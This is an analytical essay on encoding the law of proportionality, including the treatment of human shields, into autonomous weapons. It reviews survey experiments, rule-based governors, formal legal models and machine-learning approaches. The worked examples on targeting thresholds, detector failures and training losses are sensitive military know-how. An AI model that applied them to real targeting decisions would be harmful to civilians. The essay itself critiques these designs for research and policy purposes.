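Members of the public may be better at this task than De Wijze and colleagues found. OpenGlobalRights describes three experiments on a large, representative sample of Americans in August 2014. The scenarios included strikes that would kill 20 or 200 civilians and targets of low or high rank. The published article, *Not Just a War Theory*, reports that people were less willing to accept civilian deaths when the military advantage was smaller. People may find it easier to approve or reject a described strike than to come up with a number.

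These respondents also strongly favoured protecting American soldiers. A 2026 experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin found that Americans preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even when this reduced the chance of success. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* explains that they also cared which weapon the military used, even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. A model of public judgment would therefore include preferences that are not part of the proportionality rule.

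In *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations*, Kimhi and Kasher (2015) asked 357 Israeli combat soldiers, reservists and students how much force to use against a wanted terrorist in a house with other people inside. Heavy fire, such as anti-tank missiles, would protect the soldiers better but put the civilians in more danger. Agreement with the proportionality principle predicted people's choices better than their religiosity, politics or authoritarian attitudes did. Their stated principles therefore matched their stated choices, but the study did not observe what any of them did during a real raid.

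### The stranger in the farmhouse

An attacker often does not know who is near a target. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) tested what people assume in that situation. In the first experiment, 464 Americans read about a US pilot who could fire a missile at a farmhouse in Iraq. The missile would kill one other person along with an Islamic State fighter known for making chemical weapons.

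If the other person was also an Islamic State soldier, 77.9 per cent of respondents said the pilot should fire. The figure was 24.2 per cent if the person was an innocent farmer and 58.5 per cent if the description gave no information about the person. This last figure is about 64 per cent of the way from 24.2 to 77.9, so if support rises in proportion to the chance that the person is an enemy, respondents treated the stranger as about 64 per cent likely to be one.

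Participants also rated how much the second person deserved to be killed, and they gave the stranger a higher score than any of the non-combatants, including a man who agreed with the group's extremism. This supports the researchers' explanation that people tend to presume guilt, over the possibility that participants found it easier to approve a death without knowing who would die.

Danielson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with 271 Americans in 2020, and again with a fictional war. British participants were less willing to bomb. The researchers attribute this to weaker support for "total war", the view that a war is between whole nations and civilians are legitimate targets.

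A tendency to presume guilt conflicts with the law's presumption of civilian status. The participants were members of the public, and training may weaken the tendency in officers. But if some of it remains, a model trained on officers' decisions could learn it.

### The missing experiment on shields

Experiments that vary shielding itself are hard to find. A direct test would keep the target and the expected deaths the same, and change only whether the civilians live nearby, came to protect the target, or are there because fighters locked them in. Researchers should ask participants about blame and acceptable deaths separately.

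Suppose people accepted up to ten deaths among ordinary residents but up to twenty among coerced shields at the same target. They might be giving each shield half weight, or doubling the limit for the whole strike when shields are present. Researchers could test which by describing a strike that would kill fourteen residents and one shield. People who gave shields half weight would reject it, because the weighted total of 14.5 exceeds ten, while people who doubled the limit would approve it, because fifteen deaths is below twenty.

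The public's views on blame are better documented. In September 2025 the Institute for Governance and Civics (2025) at Florida State University polled Americans about civilian deaths in Gaza. Respondents were split over whether Israel intended the deaths or Hamas's tactics were largely responsible, and younger and more liberal people were more sceptical of Israel's motives. But the poll was not an experiment, so it cannot show whether information about shielding changes people's minds. Some respondents may blame Hamas because they already support Israel.

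The closest experiments concern civilians who help the enemy's war effort. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, asked 3,000 Americans to assess attacks that differed in features such as the target and the expected casualties. They did not find consistent evidence that respondents preferred attacks that endangered civilians who helped the enemy to attacks that endangered other civilians. Respondents should have had that preference if they agreed with some moral philosophers that civilians who contribute to an unjust war have a weaker claim to protection. Dill and Schubiger left the civilians' motives out of the design because they thought it highly unrealistic that the United States would know them.

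This gives some reason to doubt that the public would discount voluntary shields, but contributing to a war is not the same as choosing to stand at a target. Dill and Schubiger also discuss an Israeli study in which support for an attack depended on how the text described the victims. The researchers could not tell whether people were responding to the word "civilians" or to what the victims had done. The American experiments of 2014 also found that the victims' politics affected support. An experiment on shielding would therefore have to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the phrase "human shield".

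### Different facts, different values and noise

People who give different numbers may be assuming different facts, applying different values or answering partly at random. Better information can reduce disagreement about facts, and averaging several answers can reduce noise. Differences in values remain until someone with authority chooses between them.

An extension of Sulitzeanu-Kenan's formula shows the problem. Let *N* = *kVe* be the number of deaths a person accepts, where *V* is the military value they assume, *k* is the number of deaths they accept per unit of value, and *e* is a random factor that changes each time they answer. Suppose one officer accepts two deaths and another accepts forty. If the second officer assumes the target is four times as valuable, a fivefold difference remains, which could come from *k*, *e* or both. Asking the officers how valuable they think the target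 is would help to measure *V*, and giving them the same case again several weeks later would help to measure *e*.

*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States that partly separated facts from values. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes the method. In most of the studies, participants read about a country that was defending itself and planned to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. They gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. The researchers separately measured how many deaths participants thought were unavoidable.

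People on the right accepted more deaths than people on the left. This was true for real rivals, strategic partners and invented countries, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as outside observers. The difference was linked to how much people cared about harm and fairness to individuals, not to how much they cared about group loyalty. In the last study, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their own political side either opposed or accepted civilian casualties. The data changed what participants believed about their side but not how many deaths they accepted.

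These results are good evidence that much of the political gap comes from values, so giving everyone the same casualty estimate would probably not remove it. But values can also affect which facts people believe. *Law Wars* (Krebs, 2020), a survey experiment conducted in 2017 with 2,000 Israelis, found that legal labels could lead people to deny the facts of an incident. Investigators who call a strike a war crime may therefore make it harder to agree on what happened.

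Knowing the outcome can also distort people's view of the facts. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, Kneer and Skoczeń (*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*) found that when an action had ended in harm, people thought the harm had been more likely beforehand and were then more inclined to see negligence.

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, studied the same problem in military investigations. Investigators should disregard what happened after an attack, but learning about civilian harm still affected participants' judgments. Expertise reduced the bias somewhat, and people with experience of operational decisions may be less prone to it than legal experts. Researchers who ask experts to judge past strikes should hide the outcomes from them.

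There is less evidence about noise. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports that people made coherent judgments in a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. If experts are similarly consistent, much of the spread in their answers may reflect stable differences in *k*. A designer could not remove those differences by averaging, because the average would depend on which experts were chosen.

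### From a questionnaire to a real strike

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues defend the use of short written scenarios by citing research in which responses to such scenarios predicted the behaviour of citizens and professionals. That research did not concern combat, where decisions differ in ways that could increase or reduce disagreement.

An officer in an operations room judges a particular strike, perhaps with a lawyer's advice and a cut-off value set in advance, and can change the plan instead of accepting or refusing it. The officer rarely has to come up with a maximum number of deaths, so two officers who would write very different numbers on a questionnaire might make the same decision. But scenarios usually give every participant the number of civilians present and the value of the target, while real officers have to work these out from incomplete intelligence. The officer who approved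 the strike at al-Jadida, for example, did not know that anyone was sheltering in the house.

Survey wording also affects the answers. Researchers at UMass Amherst found that Americans were more willing to go along with war crimes when the Geneva Conventions were not mentioned. This could matter when a survey describes an attack without mentioning the law, because military lawyers and rules of engagement regularly remind officers of it.

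Answers can also depend on whether respondents are civilians or members of the military. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants imagined commanding a deployed force and had to decide whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into their camp. Civilian participants were about equally divided, but about 80 per cent of military participants refused. The case did not involve an attack, so the experiment did not directly test proportionality judgments, but the difference between the groups is a reason not to use the public as a substitute for officers.

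Experiments on everyday moral choices are also a poor substitute. In three studies, Watkins and Laham (2019) found that people were more willing in war than in peace to accept one person's death to save five. The difference was greatest when the one person belonged to a different group from the decision-maker, as civilians near an enemy target usually do.

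## Hand-written rules and formal models for machines

Experts disagree about how many civilian deaths a target can justify, so a designer cannot get the number by asking them. Engineers and lawyers have still tried to write the proportionality judgment down for machines. They can specify how to compare harm with advantage, but in every design people must supply the target's value and the amount of harm it can justify. None of these designs has a separate category for human shields, although adding one to a formula would take a single line.

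### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed the best-known early design at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the abstract of his first report, quoted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, he recommended building ethical limits into a robot's behaviour from the start and suppressing unethical actions after its software had generated them. By 2009 his team had built a prototype of the suppression part, called the ethical governor, with US Army funding and run it in a simulator.

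The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon. Before it allows a strike, four conditions must hold:

1. The software is confident enough about what the target is. People set the minimum confidence before the mission.
2. No prohibition applies, whether it comes from the law of war or from the rules of engagement.
3. At least one obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
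4. Some combination of weapon and release position would keep the expected harm acceptable.

If any condition fails, the governor blocks the strike. Because of the third condition, the robot fires only when its orders require it, even if the law would allow a strike.

Each prohibition is a logical statement. One of them, in effect, forbids the robot to fire if it has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in permanent memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission.

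To check the fourth condition, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least harm. It rules out positions that would break a prohibition. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less powerful weapon, and it blocks the strike when no weapons are left. The limit depends on the target's importance, on a scale from one to five:

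| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical. The table sets no ceiling for "High", so under it no attack on a target of the highest importance could be disproportionate.

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside an approved strike zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. That rule protected only the site, so it would not have applied to a funeral in an open field.

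In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb without structural damage to either building, although anyone in the taxi might die. The convoy's importance was two, so the designers had evidently classed a death in the taxi as low collateral damage. They had invented the bomb's danger radius, 2,000 feet for civilians and 500 feet for buildings. They checked the apartment building against the 500-foot radius, so its residents could still have been within the radius for civilians.

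People had therefore made all the value judgments before the simulated drone took off, by choosing the target's importance, the table, the strike zones and the confidence thresholds. The governor only searched for a less harmful weapon and position. This search is useful, but it is closer to the legal duty to take precautions than to the proportionality judgment.

The governor would treat shields as non-combatants if it detected them, whether or not they had volunteered. Suppose an officer gives the rocket launcher on the apartment roof an importance of two, and a strike would cause low collateral damage. If the crew brings in enough people to raise the damage to medium, the governor blocks the strike. If the officer had rated the launcher at five, no number of shields would make the governor block the strike. The officer's rating therefore determines how much the shields matter, though the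 officer may not have considered shields when choosing it.

Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, objects that tables of this kind only move the vagueness from one term to another, because their users must decide what "medium" means instead of what "excessive" means.

### A limit for each type of target

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) proposed setting numerical limits on collateral damage. Both worked at the US Naval War College and were responding to Human Rights Watch's call to ban fully autonomous weapons. They had no doubt that a machine could estimate collateral damage, since the procedure already relies on data and formulas.

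Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on context. Destroying a command post brings a greater advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, and a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher did not expect machines to assess military advantage well on their own soon. They suggested that people decide beforehand how many civilian deaths each type of target can justify.

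Schmitt and Thurnher gave the example of a limit of one civilian death per tank, which they thought would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If even one death would be too many, the commander should not launch the weapon. A limit that nobody can change during the mission has to be very conservative. Otherwise operators should be able to adjust it before launch or by remote control. Schmitt and Thurnher also expected later systems to adjust their own limits, for example by allowing more harm when they find a concentration of tanks.

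They would handle doubt in much the same way. A small body would lower the probability that a person is a combatant, and a visible weapon would raise it. People would set the level of doubt at which the system holds fire, and could accept more doubt on an active battlefield. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the presumption of civilian status also applies to the people in a proportionality calculation, so a weapon would need this threshold for bystanders as well as targets. They mention in a footnote that human shields would complicate targeting, but do not add any to the tank example.

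A conservative limit helps when experts disagree. If three officers would accept at most one, five and forty deaths in a strike on the same supply depot, all three would accept a strike that stays within a limit of one, so the designer does not have to find out who is right. The two officers with higher limits would object, however, that the weapon was passing up lawful strikes.

Even under a low limit, civilian deaths can add up. A weapon that applies a limit of one civilian death to each of ten tanks could kill ten civilians in an afternoon without any commander having considered whether the ten deaths together were justified.

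A more common objection is that a target may lose its value while the weapon is still searching for it. Zając replies that pilots and submarine crews who lose contact with headquarters may also act on outdated orders. This is a good answer when only headquarters could know about the change, but a weaker one when the change is visible on the spot. A pilot might notice that the crew has abandoned a tank, but a weapon would account for this only if its designers had prepared for it.

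Zając thinks philosophers may justifiably call the lack of a common unit for harm and advantage an intractable problem, but he points out that people can still rule out extreme answers. Saving the cathedral of Notre Dame might be worth one life or ten, but sacrificing a thousand seems clearly excessive. Nobody could sensibly say that making seven families homeless is acceptable to save one life but making eight homeless is not, yet a program has to draw a line like that somewhere.

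The exception is an attack whose sole purpose is to save lives. Zając quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that a country must weigh its own soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. This would give a designer a numerical ratio. But Schmitt and Thurnher hold that protecting one's own forces belongs to the law on precautions and is not part of military advantage. On their reading, the designer could not use Hurka's ratio in the proportionality test.

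Schmitt and Thurnher answer the problem of units by pointing out that the law requires reasonableness, not "surgical precision", of machines and people alike. That is a fair defence of using a rough number, but it does not help anyone choose between one civilian per tank and five.

### The Amsterdam models

Lawyers and computer scientists in the Netherlands have since expressed the comparison in formulas. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock, Magdalena Pacholska and Tom van Engers, presents a weighting model for decision support systems. It also discusses whether users could explain the model's results and how the model would fit the legal standard of a reasonable commander.

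Kwik, Zurek and van Engers (2022), in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, give the clearest version of the test. An attack is lawful if

*IH* ÷ *MA* ≤ *p*

where *IH* is the incidental harm, *MA* is the military advantage and *p* is the highest ratio that is not excessive. They do not give *p* a value. It plays the same role as Sulitzeanu-Kenan's coefficient *k*. The formula therefore states precisely what people have to decide, without deciding it for them.

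Another formula covers the duty to minimise harm, by selecting the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Here is how the two tests might work for the launcher on the roof, with invented numbers:

| Option | Expected deaths | Military advantage | Deaths per unit of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Small warhead now | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Wait until the launcher moves | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

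If *p* is 1, the large bomb is unlawful and the other two options are proportionate. If the designer had scored advantage out of 100 instead of 10, *p* would have to be 0.1 to give the same answers, so a value for *p* has no meaning without a defined scale.

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) adds minimum goals that a commander sets for the mission. The system can run all the tests in parallel, and an option must pass every one. If the commander needs an advantage of at least 6, waiting falls short. The small warhead meets the goal and is proportionate, but it fails the minimisation test because waiting has the lowest ratio. The system would report that no lawful attack exists, although the law does not require a commander to give up half the advantage. Applying the commander's goal first would fix this. Writing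 the rule as a formula lets people find such mistakes before anyone uses it.

The 2023 model treats military advantage as a combination of narrower values, such as ground gained and disruption of enemy activity. To handle uncertainty, it lists the possible results of an attack, multiplies each result's score by its probability and adds up the products. It leaves out results with no reasonable chance of happening, meaning those whose probability is below some threshold *t*.

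The choice of *t* can decide whether a strike is allowed. Suppose a strike on a rocket store has a 90 per cent chance of killing two civilians, a 9 per cent chance of killing ten, and a 1 per cent chance of setting off the rockets and killing 200. The expected toll is 1.8 + 0.9 + 2, or 4.7 deaths. If *t* is 2 per cent, the explosion is left out of the calculation and the expected toll falls to 2.7. A limit of four deaths would then allow a strike that it would otherwise forbid. The law does not set a probability below which a possible disaster can be ignored.

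The way the model scores civilian welfare could cause a similar error. Zurek and colleagues describe this value as inversely proportional to harm. Taken literally, one death scores 1, two deaths score 0.5 and 100 deaths score 0.01. An attack equally likely to kill one person or 100 would average 0.505, slightly better than the 0.5 for an attack certain to kill two, even though it would kill about 50 people on average. Engineers could avoid this by averaging the deaths before converting them into a score.

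Zurek and colleagues concede that the hardest part is scoring the options, not comparing them. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is much less clear whether killing a health worker is worse than killing a farmer, or how much worse it is to destroy a museum than a hotel. Equally reasonable commanders might reach different decisions about the same attack. Human judgments would determine the scores whether they came from a hand-written formula or from software trained on examples that people have labelled.

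The models also assume that other software can list the available attacks and recognise lawful targets. Kwik and colleagues call their design deliberately optimistic, and the 2023 article does not discuss any particular attack. The work is good evidence that programmers can express the legal tests, but it provides much less evidence that a machine could apply them well.

Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules for the legal tests, so that investigators can check them, but would allow less transparent methods elsewhere. An investigator could then see that 0.75 was below *p* without learning why the launcher scored 8. A discount for human shields would be equally hard to see, because a designer would have to put it inside the harm score. A harm score of six could mean six bystanders, or two bystanders and eight shields counted at half weight, and the final test would look the same.

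HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, warns that numerical considerations in targeting often overshadow humanitarian ones. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* also argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the judgment of context that the law requires.

### The safety switch and the newest models

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objected that Arkin's governor only blocks attacks that other software has already proposed, and that a limited set of constraints might block many legitimate attacks. Musandu's "safety switch" would instead release the weapon only after checking the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the owner's own ethics.

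The weapon's sensors would generate a "codified key", a record of the target's characteristics, including whether it is hostile and its assumed worth. The key would then trigger a switching rule. One rule allows a pre-programmed attack, another forbids the attack, and another prompts a human operator to carry it out. If a key triggers more than one rule, the weapon waits for a new key.

Musandu leaves military necessity and overall proportionality to the people who deploy the weapon. During the mission, proportionality means only that the weapon selects a suitable response to a hostile target. This avoids the difficulty of programming military advantage, but it leaves out what should happen if civilians arrive after launch. A shot from the launcher on the apartment roof could trigger the rule for attacking aggressors, and the families below would affect the outcome only if someone had written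 a prohibition that covered them. Another rule would let the weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile, which fits poorly with leaving the important judgments to people.

A more recent design replaces the formula with a table of expert judgments. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026) combines three levels of civilian injury, three levels of civilian death, damage or no damage to civilian objects, and three levels of military advantage. This gives 54 combinations, each labelled proportionate or disproportionate. For example, an attack is labelled disproportionate if it combines low injury, medium deaths and damage to civilian objects with low military advantage.

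When Maathuis counted only physical harm, 34 of the 54 combinations were proportionate. Including psychological harm reduced this to 30. In a simulation that made all the inputs equally likely, the share of disproportionate attacks rose from 37.0 to 44.4 per cent. These figures are 20 and 24 out of 54, so the simulation only reproduced the table's proportions. The comparison shows how much the results depend on what counts as harm, but not whether the experts' labels were right. A discount for shields could make more combinations proportionate by lowering the rating for deaths from "high" to "medium".

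Maathuis (2026) separately criticises existing tools for treating proportionality as a fixed threshold or a simple trade-off. But the table is also fixed, and in the basic version of the model, the results of earlier attacks do not affect later ones.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated an officer and an AI system planning a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. The attack could also cut hospitals' data links. The simulation began with assumed values for factors such as trust, expertise and uncertainty. For the first 30 minutes, military advantage slightly outweighed the risk to civilians. Then trust collapsed, the AI system lost its authority and the military advantage became negative, because the model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI system's authority. The enemy's air defences were worth as much as before,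 so the number no longer measured military advantage.

### One rule for human shields

A designer could add human shields to the Amsterdam test quite easily. After taking all feasible precautions, the weapon may attack a lawful target only if

*B* + *cF* + *vW* ≤ *rA*

The left side contains the expected deaths of bystanders (*B*), forced shields (*F*, weighted by *c*) and willing shields (*W*, weighted by *v*). On the right side, *A* is the military advantage and *r* is the exchange rate, the number of deaths that each unit of advantage can justify. The rule leaves out injuries and property damage for simplicity.

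| Part of the rule | What the law provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders, *B* | Their deaths count | Fixed |
| People whose status is in doubt | The attacker must presume that they are civilians | Fixed by Additional Protocol I, but with no number for how much doubt is enough |
| Weight of a forced shield, *c* | The dominant view is full weight, but some lawyers would allow a discount | Disputed |
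| Weight of a willing shield, *v* | Anything from zero to full weight, sometimes depending on what the person does | Disputed |
| Military advantage, *A* | It must be concrete and direct | No scale |
| Exchange rate, *r* | The harm must not be excessive | No number |

The rule gives every bystander the same weight, which some lawyers would also dispute. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, argue that harm to a child should weigh more than harm to an adult. A weapon that followed their view would need to distinguish children from adults.

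The exchange rate can matter more than the weights. In the command post example, the toll for six bystanders, four forced shields and five volunteers is 15, 10, 8 or 6, depending on the legal position. Destroying the post is assumed to be worth five units of advantage.

| Exchange rate, *r* | Most deaths allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | All four positions forbid the attack |
| 2 | 10 | Counting everyone in full forbids it, and the other three positions allow it |
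| 3 | 15 | All four positions allow it |

The dispute about shields affects the result only when *r* is 2. The highest toll is two and a half times the lowest, whereas Zając thinks plausible answers to comparisons like this can differ by a factor of ten or more. Even if every lawyer agreed on how to count shields, whoever chose *r* would still decide many cases. The weights given to shields would matter more at a target with many shields and few bystanders.

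The value of *r* is also not the point at which harm and advantage are equal. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* stresses that the rule is not a balancing test, because it forbids only excessive harm. Even a designer who found the break-even point would still have to decide how far beyond it an attack could go.

The rule also needs to cover people whose motives are unclear. Suppose ten people are in a stairwell, each with a 60 per cent chance of being a volunteer, and the rule gives volunteers no weight. If the program averaged over the possibilities, as the Amsterdam model does for the results of an attack, it would count four people. Under Schmitt's presumption that shields are involuntary when their willingness is unclear, it would count all ten. Averaging is reasonable when the number of people inside is uncertain, but using it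 for their status would remove the protection that the presumption gives them.

### Counting everyone and holding fire when in doubt

A more conservative rule would give every shield full weight, use a low exchange rate, and hold fire whenever it was unclear whether the harm would stay within the limit. Zając quotes Haque's argument that soldiers should not carry out attacks that are not clearly proportionate, because harming civilians "is wrong unless it is proportionate". Schmitt's compromise for forced shields instead allows the attack when proportionality is uncertain. Zając reads current law as permitting attacks in cases of doubt, so the conservative rule would be stricter than the law.

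Its main benefit is that the weapon no longer has to determine why anyone is there, so nobody has to choose between the ICRC's view of voluntary human shields and Schmitt's. The designer still has to choose *r* and *A*, unless the weapon may strike only when expected civilian harm is zero.

Zając argues that even under such a strict limit, autonomous weapons could fight in most naval environments, almost all air combat, and some places on land, such as deserts and fortified zones. But those places have few civilians to use as shields. When the target is a launcher on an apartment building, following the rule mostly means not using an autonomous weapon.

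The enemy could exploit that decision. With a limit of zero, one visible civilian would protect the launcher, and its rockets might go on killing people elsewhere. The weapon could reduce this problem by referring the target to a commander. Zając suggests something similar for when communications are poor, with the machine sending its casualty estimate and the commander judging proportionality. The shield would then give the enemy a delay instead of complete protection, unless the enemy could also jam the link.

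Holding fire can also lead to more civilian deaths at the target itself. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an autonomous weapon may do less harm than one controlled by people. Suppose an autonomous munition would kill one civilian, while the only crewed aircraft available carries a bomb that would kill six, and either attack would be proportionate. If the autonomous weapon is forbidden to harm any civilians, the commander might use the aircraft instead, and five more people would die. Letting the commander override the limit would prevent this, but the commander would then be making the proportionality judgment for that strike.

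Counting everyone in full does not help people the weapon fails to detect, such as residents behind concrete walls. A designer could treat every room the sensors cannot see into as a case of doubt, but then the weapon would hardly ever fire in a city.

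## Machine learning tests: recognising shields and imitating human judgment

Engineers who cannot write down the proportionality rule could instead train a model on examples. To recognise shields, the model would have to find the people near a target and infer whether they are fighters, bystanders, captives or volunteers. To imitate human judgment, it would have to predict how much civilian harm people would accept in attacking that target. Detectors still miss many people seen from the air, and coercion often produces no sign that a sensor could record. Imitating human judgments is technically easier, but when the humans disagree, the engineers' choice of training method determines which answer the model learns.

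### Finding people from the air

From high altitude, a person may take up only a few pixels. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, an American system that could watch a whole city from 7,000 metres. Each pixel covered about 15 centimetres of ground, so a person's shoulders would have been about three pixels wide. People can look small from lower altitudes too. VisDrone is a widely used collection of images that drones took over 14 Chinese cities from 100 metres or less. According to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026), 54 per cent of the labelled objects in VisDrone, which include vehicles as well as people, are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

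Nguyen and colleagues report that one standard detector's performance fell by 50 per cent when researchers moved it from ground-level photographs to VisDrone. That detector is several years old, but recent results are also weak for models small enough to run on a drone. The detector in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) had a precision of 0.574 (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.410 (the share of the people present that it found). At those rates, with 100 people in view, it would miss 59 and report about 30 who were not there.

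Better benchmark scores do not guarantee success in the field. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a detector with a recall of 84 per cent that produced no useful lead in a real search for a missing person. When another type of detector was run on images from a police search over forest, less than 3.5 per cent of its detections were correct. Colour cameras rarely found people who were still or partly hidden. Militaries may have better sensors than these civilian researchers, but human shields are often indoors, where they are harder to see than someone lost in a forest.

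Each person the detector misses lowers the weapon's estimate of how many people a strike would kill. Suppose ten people are near a launcher, the detector finds four of them, and the limit is five deaths, so the weapon would fire. Engineers who knew that the detector found 40 per cent of people could divide its count by 0.4, which would give the correct total of ten. But if everyone is indoors and the detector finds nobody, the corrected count is still zero.

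### Telling a captive from a volunteer

A system that detected every person present would still have to work out who they were and why they were there. Nguyen and colleagues survey research on detecting people, identifying them and recognising them again in other footage, none of which requires a system to infer why someone is there. VisDrone's ten labels include pedestrian, bicycle and van, but none describes a role such as hostage.

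Systems can try to infer a person's or vehicle's status from visible objects, but the inference can be wrong. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of software that helps a submarine crew classify a fishing boat. The boat carries a harpoon, which makes the software more likely to label it "military". A heatmap shows the operator the harpoon's influence, so the operator can correct the mistake. A heatmap would be less useful for identifying human shields, because it might highlight a man's raised arms but could not show whether someone had ordered him to raise them.

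Some coercion is visible, as when fighters push a family up a staircase at gunpoint. Often, though, people are held by a locked door, a threat against a relative or an order from the night before. A captive and a volunteer sitting in the same stairwell may then look identical on camera. Intercepted phone calls might help distinguish them, although fighters can tell captives what to say.

This also makes it hard to train a model. Engineers would need many examples in which they knew why each person was there, but the people who died can't explain, and survivors may be afraid to. If soldiers labelled the examples instead, the model would learn what soldiers assume about the people they see. A model trained on actors playing captives and volunteers would learn how actors portray fear.

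If volunteers were rare, even an accurate classifier could be wrong about most of the people it labelled as volunteers. Suppose ten out of 1,000 people near targets are volunteers, and a classifier labels 90 per cent of volunteers and 90 per cent of everyone else correctly. It would identify nine of the volunteers but also label 99 other people as volunteers. A weapon that gave volunteers no weight would leave all 108 out of the toll, including the 99 who should have counted.

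### Training a model on human judgments

Researchers could avoid the recognition problem by giving a model a written description of each strike, including who is present and why. They would pair each description with an officer's answer, such as the largest number of civilian deaths the target could justify. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the loss, a penalty for the difference between its answers and the officers'.

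If officers give different answers to the same case, as they did in the experiments on expert disagreement, the model cannot match them all. Suppose five officers set limits of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 100 deaths. If the penalty is the absolute error (the size of the difference), the model's best answer is the median, 5. Its total error is 5 + 3 + 0 + 5 + 95 = 108, and any other answer gives a higher total. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the mean, 117 ÷ 5 = 23.4. Squaring gives large errors much more weight, so the limit of 100 pulls the best answer upwards.

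An engineer could also penalise limits that are too high more heavily than ones that are too low. The table shows what a model would learn from the same five officers under each method.

| Penalty during training | Limit the model learns | Strike expected to kill 4 | Strike expected to kill 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, tripled when the model's limit is too high | 2 | Refuse | Refuse |
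| Absolute error | 5 | Allow | Refuse |
| Squared error | 23.4 | Allow | Allow |

Four of the five officers would refuse the strike expected to kill 12 people, but the model trained on squared error would allow it. Engineers often choose squared error because it is mathematically convenient, but here that choice would settle a legal question on which the officers disagreed. Collecting more answers would make the median and the mean more stable, but it would not show which one to use.

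The choice would remain even if officers were asked only to approve or refuse each strike. For a strike expected to kill eight people, the officers with limits of 10 and 100 would approve and the other three would refuse. A model trained on their answers could accurately predict a 40 per cent chance of approval. That might help a commander who wants to know how divided the officers are, but an autonomous weapon must either fire or not. Someone would have to decide whether it may fire with 40 per cent approval, with a majority or only when everyone agrees.

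Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show a similar effect when a program chooses the weights for competing values. They compared two invented situations in which an autonomous weapon might operate. The first scored 15 for force protection, which stood for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. The second scored 8 and 10. Three methods of weighting the same scores gave these results:

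| Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The first two methods favour using the weapon in the first situation, and the third method favours using it in the second. The third method gives a value more weight the more the simulated data differ from what an expert expected. The weight of 0.93 therefore shows that the proportionality data were surprising, not that the expert considered proportionality thirteen times as important.

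Akay and colleagues also argue that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should get less weight. This makes sense for choosing between options, because a number that is the same for all of them does not help distinguish them. But Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system could use their approach to decide whether to fire. It would be a bad way to make that decision, since casualties would count least when every option killed many people.

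### What past strikes would teach

Records of real strikes show what officers approved, whether or not it was lawful, so any mistake that nobody caught would enter the training data as a correct answer. Their possible advantage over questionnaires is that the officers faced real consequences.

The records would also reflect the policy in force at the time. A model trained on approvals from the campaign against Islamic State might learn to predict the casualty cut-off value rather than the judgment that officers were supposed to make below it. It could score well on other strikes from the same year but badly on strikes from after the policy changed.

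Refusals are as important for training as approvals, but they may leave no record if staff drop a bad plan early or rework it until an officer approves. If the archive contains 950 approvals and 50 refusals, a model that approves everything will match 95 per cent of the decisions. Once officers rely on a model's advice, their later approvals will partly repeat its earlier answers, so training on them would make the model look more accurate than it is.

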